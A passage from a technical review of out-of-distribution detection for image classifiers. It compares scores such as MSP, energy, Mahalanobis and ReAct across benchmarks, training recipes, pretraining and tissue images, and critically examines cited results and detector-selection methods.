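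Winkens and colleagues argue that near-OOD inputs matter more in practice because they are more common. A system that reads medical scans will often receive one from a patient with an unusual combination of conditions, but rarely one from a completely broken sensor.

### Shared features and shared logits

In photographs, wolves look like dogs in most respects. Suppose, to simplify, that a classifier for dogs, cats and trucks has only three features, which measure fur, a long muzzle and wheels. The dog logit is fur + muzzle − wheels, the cat logit is fur − muzzle − wheels, and the truck logit is wheels − fur − muzzle.

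| Photograph | Fur, muzzle, wheels | Logits (dog, cat, truck) | MSP | Energy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 4, 3, 0 | 7, 1, −7 | 0.998 | 7.0 |
| Wolf | 4, 4, 0 | 8, 0, −8 | 0.9997 | 8.0 |
| House number | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0, −1, 0 | 0.42 | 0.9 |

Both scores easily flag the house number, but they rank the wolf as *more* familiar than the dog because the wolf's muzzle is longer, and a stronger dog-like feature can only count as stronger evidence for "dog". *CORE* shows the same pattern in real networks, where energy scores separate far-OOD images from ID images but overlap for near-OOD and ID images.

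Suppose a network that was never trained on wolves has a feature that responds to some detail of a wolf's coat, but its last layer gives that feature no weight. MSP and energy are computed from the logits, so they can't use the feature to detect the wolf, but a distance score computed from the features might. If the network learned no feature that distinguishes wolves from the known classes, no post-hoc score can detect them.

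Ordinary training does little to make a network learn the features that separate a known class from a similar unknown one. Features that tell dogs from cats and trucks reduce the cross-entropy loss, but a detail that only tells dogs from wolves does not if wolves are not a training class. Winkens and colleagues built a toy example in which each point has two coordinates and the first alone separates the two known classes. Training only to classify did not encourage the network to stay sensitive to the second coordinate, which detection needed, and a density estimate on the network's features reached an AUROC of 67%.

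They addressed this by adding contrastive training. The network is given two copies of each picture, randomly cropped or recoloured, and learns to place their features close together and away from those of every other picture, including others of the same class. This requires it to keep details that distinguish one dog from another, and some of those may also distinguish a dog from a wolf. In the toy case, the AUROC rose to 100%. On CIFAR-10, the improvement was largest for the new classes most similar to the known ones.

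Contrastive training requires retraining the classifier, and later results are mixed. *Contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) finds that it produces several feature directions with high variance, which can help or harm detection depending on the score. Zhang and colleagues found that CSI, a contrastive method, scored 1.5 points higher than MSP on CIFAR-10's near sets but 11 points lower on CIFAR-100's far sets. CSI's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 62%, compared with 77% for the ordinary network, so the poor result may be due more to the training recipe than to contrastive training itself.

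Shared features also cause problems for methods that use outliers in training. Wang and colleagues object to earlier methods that push outlier features to be orthogonal to every class mean. The features of a new class that resembles a known one may well point partly in the known class's direction. Orthogonality is reasonable for inputs unlike the known classes, such as images of house numbers.

### A test of new classes and little else

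Images from a different dataset usually differ in camera, framing and processing as well as in class. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, questioned the practical relevance of benchmarks that treat other datasets as OOD, because most of the differences between the datasets are irrelevant to the task. They added that relevance depends on context. The colour of a horse's coat, for instance, is irrelevant when classifying animals but may matter a lot when classifying breeds. They recommended building benchmarks around a stated task, which in their case was object recognition.

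Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to isolate semantic shift for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They took their new classes from ImageNet-21K, which contains ImageNet-1K, so both sides went through the same collection process. Then they removed every class whose status was doubtful:

1. They dropped the known classes themselves, along with every broader or narrower category in WordNet. "Frozen dessert" went because it includes ice cream.
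2. They dropped every living thing, because WordNet's categories for them are inconsistent. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, a known class, but WordNet does not list it as a broader category.
3. They dropped classes that the classifier might reasonably absorb into a known one. A network trained on dogs and vehicles may have learned "animal" against "vehicle", in which case a cat is arguably familiar.
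4. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones by eye, which excluded violas (too like violins), and another six hours removing mislabelled images.

The next test was to detect new objects, such as capacitors and fried eggs, in photographs similar in style to the training images. The table gives AUROC (%), averaged over 13 convolutional networks, beside the results on OpenImage-O, a far-OOD set from another source. ASH-B is a version of ASH, and Max-Cosine uses the angle between an image's features and the weights of each class.

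| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Max logit | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 |

Newer detectors barely beat MSP on classes that resemble the known ones. ASH-B leads MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it by 0.3 on these classes, and ViM's 4.3-point lead disappears. Yang and colleagues report that the largest remaining gain is 0.7 points, for the max logit, but their table shows a gain of 0.9 for Max-Cosine.

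Even the max logit's 0.7-point gain is of doubtful value. Yang and colleagues compared its rankings with those of MSP and found that the two placed the new objects almost identically. The gain came from ID images that the classifier had mislabelled, which the max logit ranked as more familiar than MSP did. When the scores had to flag those images as well as the new objects, MSP reached 86.9% and the max logit 84.1%.

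If the newer scores are not detecting new classes any better, their gains elsewhere have to come from something else. Yang and colleagues found several signs that it is appearance:

- They split ImageNet-OOD, and a set of drawings and other renditions of known objects, into groups at matched distances from the training images, using features from a separately trained network. At the same distance, energy, ViM and ReAct flagged the renditions of known objects more readily than the new objects.
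- They zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a known class. The classifier stayed 98% confident, and by MSP the picture still outranked 95% of the new objects. By ViM and ReAct it had outranked more than 99% of them before the zoom and only about 61% after it.
- They applied the scores to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and should score at chance. The new objects did come out at chance, but blurred images looked unfamiliar and noisy ones looked familiar.

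MSP is less sensitive to appearance than the energy score, but it still ranked a rendition of a known object above a new object in only 48% of pairs, compared with 39% for the energy score.

ImageNet-OOD has a limitation that matters particularly for near-OOD detection: it excludes the closest relatives of many known classes, such as a wolf-like animal or an unfamiliar seal, because Yang and colleagues removed all living things and anything the classifier might absorb into a known class. Their result is strong evidence that earlier gains depended on appearance, but weaker evidence about the hardest new classes. ReAct, which did well on ImageNet in other tests, may also have scored poorly partly because Yang and colleagues applied settings from the original papers to 13 different networks.

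### Pretraining as a remedy

If near-OOD detection fails because a classifier learns too few features, a network pretrained on a much larger dataset should do better. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) made the best-known case for this in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100, and tested them with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The best earlier AUROC on this pair was about 85%.

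| Pretrained network | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | MSP, AUROC (%) | Mahalanobis, AUROC (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiT, smaller ResNet | 87.01 | 81.15 | 81.71 |
| BiT, larger ResNet | 91.55 | 83.69 | 90.10 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.40 | 90.22 | 95.31 |
| ViT-B | 90.95 | 91.89 | 95.53 |
| ViT-B with a ResNet front end | 91.71 | 92.08 | 96.23 |
| ViT-B, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.71 | 88.82 | 93.05 |
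| ViT-B, pretrained without labels | 88.95 | 81.25 | 88.78 |

The best network reached 96%, about the same as Fort and colleagues scored when they did the task themselves. They had the easier task of spotting images from the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and they don't claim their score is the best a person could do. With the datasets swapped, the same network reached 98.5%.

Pretraining alone is not enough. The smaller ResNet, pretrained on the same data, stayed below the earlier best result. In a plot of three classes, a ViT that had only been pretrained separated the classes, but the Mahalanobis distance did not identify the unfamiliar class as out-of-distribution until Fort and colleagues fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-100.

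A larger concern is that the "novel" classes may not have been new to the network. They were new to the fine-tuned classifier, but ImageNet-21K contains labeled images for about 21,000 WordNet entries, including dogs, trucks and ships. The network had therefore learned to distinguish CIFAR-10's classes from many others during pretraining. The last two rows of the table are consistent with this explanation. At nearly equal accuracy, the ViT pretrained with labels outperformed the one pretrained without them by about 4 points with the Mahalanobis distance and by more than 7 with MSP. But their pretraining methods differed in more than the use of labels, so the gap doesn't isolate the labels' effect.

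Fort and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the pretrained features. It reached 98.7% with one labelled image of each new class and 99.5% with ten. With CLIP, which had already learned to connect words with pictures from 400 million captioned images, they reached 94.8% using only the names of the new classes.

An operator whose unfamiliar inputs are everyday objects can still benefit from a network that saw such objects in pretraining. But the result is weaker evidence about classes that nobody anticipated, such as a new product or a disease missing from every training set. A cleaner test would remove the test classes from the pretraining data and repeat the fine-tuning.

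Fort and colleagues also report a gain in genomics, where pretraining without labels raised near-OOD AUROC from 66% to 77%. Even with pretraining, nearly a quarter of the pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD input were ranked in the wrong order.

Zhang and colleagues tested two large models on ImageNet-1K, both with a ViT-Base network. With a linear classifier fitted to its features, DINOv2, which Meta trained without labels, outperformed the ordinary supervised network on both near and far sets. CLIP, used without further training, was much better than the supervised network on the far sets, but the comparison on the near sets was inconclusive. The researchers cautioned that most existing scores don't work with CLIP used in this way. Both models learned from huge datasets, so the question of coverage applies to them too.

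Tests since 2025 have not settled how pretraining affects near-OOD detection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared scores on convolutional networks and fine-tuned ViTs, and found that pretrained transformers may need different scores. On the convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between the top classes did best on near-OOD data. On the ViTs, the best scores were mostly those that measure how poorly a feature vector fits the main directions of the training features. The study did not vary the amount of pretraining or the data used for it.

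On NINCO, the more accurate of Müller and Hein's two transformers was worse at detection, and Bitterwolf and colleagues' best detector, which used a pretrained transformer, missed nearly all the Galápagos fur seals. Neither result shows whether the network lacked the features needed for detection or the distance score failed to use them, and it would take an oracle probe to find out.

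## Whether a gain carries over to other models and data

Researchers who propose a new score usually show that it beats older ones on a few networks and datasets of their choosing. An operator has a different network and different data, so the comparison is useful only if the scores rank in roughly the same order there. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) checked this for MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance in *No True State-of-the-Art?*. They trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and drew OOD images from seven datasets. Leaving out combinations with overlapping classes gave 16 pairs of ID and OOD data. No method could use OOD images for training or tuning.

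The table shows the number of pairs on which one score had a higher AUROC than another. The last column shows results from repeating the experiment with a tenth of the training images.

| Comparison | All training data | A tenth of the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

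Tajwar and colleagues concluded that none of the methods is inherently better, since none beat another on all 16 pairs. That is a strict standard, and with all the training data, the Mahalanobis distance won most of its comparisons. Win counts also don't show how large the differences were. The ranking of ODIN and Mahalanobis reversed when only the amount of training data changed, which is better evidence for the conclusion.

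They attribute the reversal to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few images. A ResNet-34 has 512 penultimate features, so the matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries, while a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set is only 5,000 images. They also tried a score that needs no covariance, the average squared distance to a sample of images from each class. It beat Mahalanobis on 10 pairs with little training data but on only 4 with the full training set. However, the networks were also trained on fewer images, so poorer features may account for part of the reversal.

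### A toy dataset that reverses the ranking

Two toy datasets show that the ranking of two OOD scores can reverse even when the classifier makes no mistakes. Each has two classes of points in a plane, and both a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour rule classify every ID test point correctly. In the first dataset, the OOD points lie far from the boundary between the classes and far from all the training points. The distance to the nearest training point detects them with an AUROC of 100%, while MSP gets 0%. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary and to a few unusual training points. MSP gets 100% and the distance score gets 32.5%.

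Suppose two classes lie on a line, one to the left of 0 and the other to the right, and the classifier's two logits at position x are x and −x. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is then 1/(1 + exp(−2|x|)), so it depends only on the distance from 0.

| Input | Position | MSP | Distance to the nearest training point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical known point | 2 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| Known point in a sparse part of its class | 4 | 0.9997 | 1 |
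| New point far away | 10 | nearly 1 | 5 |
| New point near the boundary | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.3 |

MSP ranks the far point as the most familiar of the four, while the distance score flags it. MSP gets the point near the boundary right, but the distance score ranks it as more familiar than the known point at 4, because one unusual training point happens to lie at 0.5. Which score works depends on where the new inputs fall, and an operator usually doesn't know that in advance.

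Tajwar and colleagues suggested that OOD detection is too broad a problem for any one method to be best in every setting, and that researchers should look for narrower settings where results are consistent. But when the setting was narrowed by giving ODIN and Mahalanobis some OOD images for tuning, how they compared still depended on the amount of training data. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 11 dataset pairs with all the training data and on 6 with a tenth of it.

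### One architecture, 56 ways to train it

A network's training recipe can also change the ranking. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) used 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-1K that differed only in training recipe. One used the original 2016 recipe. Others used altered images, contrastive training, modern recipes that combine many techniques, or adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes designed to fool it. None of the recipes was designed for OOD detection.

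They ran 21 post-hoc scores on every network and tested them on eight OOD sets in four categories:

- near: SSB-hard and NINCO;
- far: iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O;
- extreme: the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST;
- synthetic: the simple artificial images that accompany NINCO.

Many scores have settings that their inventors chose for networks trained in the standard way. To keep the comparison fair, Krumpl and colleagues retuned the settings for each network, using validation images that included OOD examples. If a score still failed on some network, no setting in the range they searched could fix it.

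They then used an analysis of variance to divide the differences in AUROC among their sources. One source is the interaction between network and detector, meaning how well a particular score suits a particular network. Suppose score A reaches 90% on one network and 70% on another, and score B reaches 70% and 90%. Both scores average 80%, and so do both networks, so all the variation comes from the pairing. An average over networks would not show it.

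| Source of the differences in AUROC | Share (%) |
| --- | --- |
| OOD category | 34.22 |
| Interaction of network and detector | 21.05 |
| Network alone | 9.69 |
| Detector alone | 7.08 |
| Other interactions | 17.35 |
| Unexplained | 10.62 |

The choice of detector, averaged over networks, accounts for only 7% of the variance, a third as much as the interaction between detector and network. These shares would change with a different collection of networks and OOD sets. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD sets, on which almost every score does poorly, the interaction's share rose to about a third and the OOD category's share fell to about 7%. The 56 networks also include many adversarially trained ones, which few operators would use.

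Some gains did carry over. When Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 scores on each network and averaged the ranks, SCALE came first at 5.15 and MSP was among the lower-ranked scores. So someone who didn't know how a ResNet-50 was trained would still do better, on average, with SCALE than with MSP. But SCALE's results varied a lot between networks, and it did best, or nearly best, on the plainly trained one.

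GRAM, a score from 2020 that compares activation statistics from many layers with those of the training images, had an average rank of 6.54. Its exact place is unclear because Krumpl and colleagues call it second in one sentence but in another name NNGuide, ASH and fDBD as the scores that follow SCALE. The 95% confidence intervals for SCALE (4.08 to 6.22) and GRAM (5.84 to 7.24) overlap slightly. GRAM's main advantage is consistency, as its AUROC on the other networks was on average only 1.74 points below its result on the plain ResNet-50.

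GRAM's result also depended on the implementation. Krumpl and colleagues computed the score with a modified copy of the OpenOOD code because, like the original method, it uses intermediate layers. Results for the same score can therefore differ between benchmarks partly because of how it was implemented.

### Why ReAct and SCALE suit plain training

ReAct and SCALE rely on OOD images producing a few activation spikes while ID images produce more even activations. Sun and colleagues found this pattern in a plainly trained ResNet-50, but modern training recipes change it.

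MixUp trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. The TorchVision 2 recipe combines both with stronger image alterations, label smoothing (which moves a little of the target probability to the wrong classes) and other techniques. These recipes make classifiers more accurate. The table shows their effect on two scores with iNaturalist as the OOD data.

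| Training recipe | Accuracy (%) | Largest logit, FPR@95 (%) | ReAct, FPR@95 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 76.19 | 30.62 | 16.75 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 57.70 | 40.46 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 70.93 | 58.51 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 77.52 | 88.55 |

On the original network, ReAct accepts about half as many OOD images as the largest logit does, but on the TorchVision 2 network it accepts 11 points more. The largest logit also gets worse on the newer network, because its values bunch together and the ID and OOD images overlap more. Mixed and smoothed labels are a plausible cause, since they penalise full confidence, so training no longer pushes the logits of familiar images as high.

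Krumpl and colleagues also found that the penultimate feature vectors became shorter and less varied from the original training recipe through MixUp and CutMix to TorchVision 2. The TorchVision 2 network had more than a hundred times the original network's share of near-zero activations. The activation pattern that ReAct relies on changed step by step across the same recipes.

In the earlier example with ten activations, SCALE enlarged the ID image's features more than the OOD image's only because the ID image's eight small activations were larger. If a training recipe pushed all the small activations to zero, the sum before pruning would equal the sum after it for both images. SCALE would then multiply both images' features by exp(1), or about 2.7, and would do no better than the plain energy score.

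Scores that use distances or broader statistics of the features, such as nearest neighbours, the relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM, deteriorated less under these recipes. Krumpl and colleagues recommend these scores for networks trained with advanced recipes, and say that the methods that rank highest on established benchmarks usually remain reliable for plainly trained networks. They found a similar split on a much smaller sample of four vision transformers, where the activation-shaping scores again deteriorated most.

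### Accuracy and detection

If more accurate classifiers were also better detectors, operators could improve detection by improving accuracy, and the choice of score would matter less. Sagar Vaze and colleagues made the best-known case for this link in 2022, in *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?* According to Krumpl and colleagues, Vaze's team found a significant correlation between accuracy on the known classes and the ability to recognise new ones. Ido Galil and colleagues later reported the same link for MSP across many pretrained networks.

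Among the 56 ResNet-50s, detection tended to improve with accuracy up to the original network's 76.19%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was −0.08. The table lists a few of these networks, and its last column averages AUROC over all 21 scores and all eight OOD sets.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial, strong | 56.15 | 74.45 |
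| Adversarial, moderate | 70.50 | 85.99 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 74.33 |

The most accurate network had about the same average AUROC as one that misclassified almost half of its ID images. But a correlation of −0.08 is too close to zero to show that accuracy itself harms detection. The AugMix and MixUp networks are equally accurate, yet their average AUROCs differ by more than 5 points. Among networks more accurate than the original, the training recipe matters much more than the accuracy it produces. The rising part of the curve is also based on a narrow set of networks, since most of the less accurate ones were adversarially trained.

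Krumpl and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the earlier ones to what each study varied. Vaze and Galil's teams compared many architectures but tested few scores, mainly MSP. A larger or better-designed network can be more accurate and also learn richer features, so accuracy and detection improve together. Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, and their accuracy gains above 76% came from training recipes that compress the features.

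Splitting the ID images into those the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong shows a second reason the choice of MSP matters. The table gives AUROC (%) across the 56 networks.

| Score | Correct ID images vs OOD | Misclassified ID images vs OOD | Correct vs misclassified ID images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 84.75 |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.13 | 83.96 | 63.15 |
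| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 50.03 |

MSP separates OOD images well from correctly classified ID images but poorly from misclassified ones, because it is low for both OOD and misclassified images. GRAM separates OOD images equally well from both groups of ID images, but it can't tell those groups apart, so an operator who wants to catch misclassified ID images would need another score.

Because AUROC compares random pairs of images, the overall figure is the average of the first two columns, weighted by the network's accuracy. For MSP at 56% accuracy, this gives 0.56 × 90.72 + 0.44 × 67.70, or 80.6%. At 76% accuracy it gives 85.2%, and at 81% it gives 86.3%. MSP therefore gains almost 5 points when accuracy rises from 56% to 76%, even if its AUROC on each group of images stays the same, while GRAM gains nothing.

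This arithmetic fits the pattern for individual scores, where performance rose steeply with accuracy for MSP and modestly for nearest neighbours. Above 76%, more accuracy can add only about a point to MSP, and a recipe that narrows the gap between ID and OOD logits can easily lower it by more than that. The calculation gives only a rough size for the effect because it uses averages over very different networks. On the networks trained with MixUp or CutMix, for example, detection was about equally good for correct and misclassified images.

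Label noise (wrong labels in the training data) seems to belong to the rising part of the curve. Galadrielle Humblot-Renaux and colleagues studied it in 2024 on smaller benchmarks and found a strong correlation between accuracy and detection. According to Krumpl and colleagues, this correlation came almost entirely from correctly classified ID images. Noise had lowered the accuracy of those networks, as adversarial training did for the ResNet-50s. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of what happens when someone improves a network that is already good.

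Vaze also co-authored a 2024 analysis, led by Hongjun Wang, that reported a negative correlation in large-scale tests. Krumpl and colleagues explain that it examined a narrow set of highly optimised networks in the context of training with outliers. Such a study would miss the rise at lower accuracies.

Calibration error, the mismatch between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right, also predicts detection performance poorly. Its rank correlation with detection was −0.17, and that came almost entirely from the adversarially trained networks.

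### Small images, transformers and medical scans

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier varied the architecture and the training data as well as the recipe. They trained VGG-13, an older convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained ViT, on four datasets of small images. They repeated most of their training runs with five random seeds and compared 22 scores. For each condition, they used a statistical test to identify the group of top scores that did not differ significantly. They compared OOD images only with correctly classified ID images, so their results don't reflect how the scores treat ID images that the network misclassified.

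The usual ranking of scores didn't carry over from convolutional networks to transformers. On VGG-13, the energy score and the largest logit led on near-OOD images, but scores that use the geometry of the features overtook them as the images became less similar to the training data. On the ViT, ViM or related scores were among the leaders at every distance from the training data. Simple scores based on the class probabilities were best at finding misclassified ID images on both architectures.

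Mahalanobis++, which divides features by their length, usually still beat the plain Mahalanobis distance on these small-image datasets, in 93% of the VGG-13 conditions and 61% of the ViT conditions. But it rarely made the top group there. On ImageNet models, it was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other score, while the plain distance was best in 6%.

Results on medical images are mixed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a 2023 study of medical classifiers by Till Bungert and colleagues in which no score beat MSP across all sources of failure. They also cite OpenMIBOOD, a 2025 set of medical benchmarks on which feature-based scores lead, rather than the logit-based scores that lead in many natural-image comparisons. The results probably differ because the 2023 study also counted wrong labels on familiar images as failures, which MSP is good at catching.

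### From photographs to tissue slides

Wisell and Sekeh (2026), in *SABRE*, report a much larger reversal on microscope images of tissue. They used CLIP unchanged and trained one linear layer on its features for MSP and the energy score. One group of tests used 100 ImageNet classes as ID data. The other used five tissue types from colon or stomach samples, such as fat and smooth muscle, and held out three more as the new classes.

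The table gives AUROC (%) for a ViT-B version of CLIP, averaged over five seeds. MCM, a score designed for models like CLIP, measures how well an image matches the name of the closest known class. CRC-VAL contains the same tissue types as NCT-CRC, but its images come from other scanners and hospitals. The GCHTID images are of stomach tissue.

| Score | iNaturalist | Textures | NCT-CRC (colon) | CRC-VAL (colon, other sites) | GCHTID (stomach) |
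| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 87.9 | 94.6 | 29.9 | 34.9 | 40.5 |
| Energy | 98.5 | 99.0 | 43.6 | 67.7 | 51.4 |
| MCM | 97.7 | 99.0 | 31.2 | 37.2 | 39.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 93.1 | 95.4 | 79.6 | 70.8 | 53.5 |

Energy and MCM lead on photographs, but on the first tissue set they and MSP usually rank new tissue types as more familiar than the known ones. Anyone who chose a detector from the photograph results would have done worse than chance on that set. With BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images and captions, every score improved on tissue, but the distance scores were still the strongest and MSP and MCM were still among the weakest.

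Wisell and Sekeh conclude that no fixed detector is safe across domains, but their figures for this encoder suggest a milder conclusion. The Mahalanobis distance is never more than about 5 points behind the best score on any of their seven test sets, including the two not shown here. It is slightly behind on photographs and avoids the reversals on tissue. This may not hold for other networks, since the plain Mahalanobis distance did badly on several ImageNet models in earlier comparisons, including the SwinV2-B.

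### Choosing a detector for the task

If rankings change between settings, an operator could choose a detector for each task. Methods for choosing one differ mainly in the information they need.

Wisell and Sekeh's system, SABRE, needs labelled examples of both known and new inputs from the place where the classifier will work. It uses 150 such images by default, half of them OOD. For each detector m, it computes the AUROC A on these images (as a fraction) and converts it to a weight:

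w = max(0, 2A − 1)

A detector with an AUROC of 79.6% gets a weight of 0.59, and one with 29.9% gets zero. SABRE then uses three small language models. One picks up to three detectors for each image, one summarises the evidence so far, and one supplies the weights and notes on past errors. The final score is the weighted average of the scores from the detectors it has run.

Controls on the colon images show which part does the work.

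| Method | Detectors run per image | AUROC (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The single detector that does best on these images | 1 | 79.9 |
| All nine detectors, SABRE's weights | 9 | 78.7 |
| Random choice of detectors, SABRE's weights | 2.3 | 76.6 |
| The full SABRE system | 2.6 | 76.3 |
| All nine detectors, equal weights | 9 | 68.6 |

Wisell and Sekeh acknowledge that random choice does as well as the language models, so the gain comes from the weights. SABRE stayed within about a point of the best single detector on photographs, where no detector reverses. It reached only 51.4% on the stomach tissue, where every detector is close to chance or worse, because weighting can't create a signal that none of the detectors has.

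The main comparison leaves out the simplest use of the labelled images, running only the detector that scored best on them. It also leaves out flipping the sign of a detector that does worse than chance. Flipping MSP's sign would raise its result on the colon images from 29.9% to 70.1%, but SABRE discards MSP instead.

A more serious limitation is that the labelled and test images show the same three new tissue types. The test therefore resembles the early practice of tuning ODIN on images from the test source, although no image is in both sets. An operator with 75 labelled examples of the new classes could also train a classifier to recognise them, as Fort and colleagues did very successfully with a handful of images per class. A harder test would be to calibrate the detectors on two of the new tissue types, such as debris and mucus, and check whether the chosen weights still work for the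 third, lymphocytes.

The number of labelled images made little difference. SABRE reached 78.1% with 50 labelled images and 75.7% with 250. More labels shouldn't make the weights worse, so differences of a few points in these tests, which use 500 images each, are probably noise.

MetaOOD, another selection method, needs no labelled OOD images from the new task. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, it uses detectors' past results on benchmark datasets and a language model's embeddings of short descriptions of the datasets and networks. It depends on the new task resembling some benchmark in ways that a description captures. Benchmarks consisting only of photographs would probably be a poor guide to choosing a detector for tissue slides.

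Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's own method needs the least information about the task. It uses only the training features and the weights of the classifier itself:

1. Compute eight measures of neural collapse, such as how tightly each class's features cluster and how closely the last layer's weights line up with the class means.
2. For each of the 22 scores, fit a small model on other networks that predicts from these eight numbers whether the score will be among the best.
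3. Apply the fitted models to the new network and shortlist every score with a predicted probability of at least one half.

They fitted the models on VGG-13 networks and applied them to ResNet-18s. They judged each shortlist by its regret, which is the gap in AUGRC (an error measure) between its best member and the best of all 22 scores. Lower regret is better.

| Choice of detector | Near | Mid | Far |
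| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortlist from neural-collapse measures | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Best fixed detector (CTM) | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |

The prediction beats the random shortlist in all three groups, so the geometry of the features contains useful information about which scores will work. But random shortlists also beat the best fixed detector, because each shortlist has about eight scores and the regret counts only the best of them. The operator would still have to find that best score, and the method gives no way to do so without OOD examples.

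The prediction also works only between closely related networks. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned ViTs, a random shortlist had about the same regret as a predicted shortlist of the same size.

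## Whether known classes alone can teach a classifier to spot new ones

*Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an ICML position paper, argues that a better score won't fix the failures described so far. An operator wants to know whether an input came from another distribution, and scores from a classifier trained only on known classes don't measure that. A distance score measures whether the input's features are unusual, and MSP measures how uncertain the classifier is between its labels. The paper calls the whole practice of using such classifiers for out-of-distribution detection "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix".

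Li and colleagues claim that training a network to separate trucks from cars doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog, and that its designers can't specify what else it should learn without knowing which new inputs will arrive. They don't claim that new classes are hard to detect in themselves, since a dog looks nothing like a truck.

### Features the training task never needed

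In their simplest demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and used dogs as the new class. The network classified the known classes with 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. In a plot of the two main directions of the features, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. Fur is enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, so training probably did little to make the network represent finer details. They also trained LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, on automobiles and trucks. It labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly identical to its confidence on real trucks.

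The argument is easiest to make for these small networks. An ImageNet classifier has to tell dozens of dog breeds apart, which takes much finer features. The 53.7% also has two possible explanations. The features may not separate dogs from cats at all, or they may separate them along a direction that the plot doesn't show and that has little effect on the distance because it is one of hundreds.

An oracle probe, like the one Balachandran used to look for leaks, can distinguish these explanations. Li and colleagues train the probe, a linear classifier, on the penultimate-layer features of labelled ID and OOD images and test it on held-out ones. No operator could deploy it, because it needs examples of the inputs it has to detect, but it provides an estimate of the best possible result. If the probe reaches 92%, Li and colleagues treat the remaining 8 points as error that no score computed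 from those features can remove.

They applied the probe to two ResNets and two ViTs trained on ImageNet, and it could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder OOD sets. They then compared twelve networks of different sizes. The largest was a ViT-G/14 version of DINOv2, pretrained on internet-scale data. Its probe still put more than 5% of pairs in the wrong order on ImageNet-OOD, whose new classes resemble the training data in style. The best of six standard scores consistently did worse than the probe.

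The probe is a weaker limit than it seems, partly because it is linear. In the earlier example, with class means at (3, 0) and (−3, 0) and a novel input at (0, 0), any linear rule ranks half of the known images above the novel input and half below it, so its AUROC is 50%. The Mahalanobis distance does much better because most known images lie far closer to a class mean than the novel input does. Linear probes are more powerful with hundreds of features, but their error still overstates the irreducible error.

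The probe also uses only last-layer features. Guglielmo and Masana found that some middle layers separated OOD images better than the usual scores did, and Krumpl and colleagues found that scores using richer internal representations were more robust across training recipes. A score that uses those layers could beat the last-layer probe. Its designer would still have to decide which differences in the early layers matter, because those layers also respond to lighting and texture.

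The DINOv2 result doesn't quite support the claim about training either. DINOv2 learned without labels, so its remaining error can't come from a training task that only required separating known classes. Ambiguous photographs in either dataset might explain part of it. The result shows that scale has not closed the gap, but it gives little evidence about why the gap exists. The three-class experiment tests the cause more directly, but Li and colleagues report only a distance score for it. A probe on those dog features would have settled the question of cause.

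### Doubt about the label and doubt about the source

Even with good features, a score that measures label uncertainty can fail on familiar images that have no single correct label and on unfamiliar ones that strongly resemble a single class.

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, and a good classifier should be uncertain about them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these multi-label images. Their average uncertainty was significantly higher than that of other ID images, and the AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. They affect the overall AUROC in proportion to their share of the ID images. If they made up a fifth of the ID images and the AUROC on the rest were 85%, the overall AUROC would be 80%.

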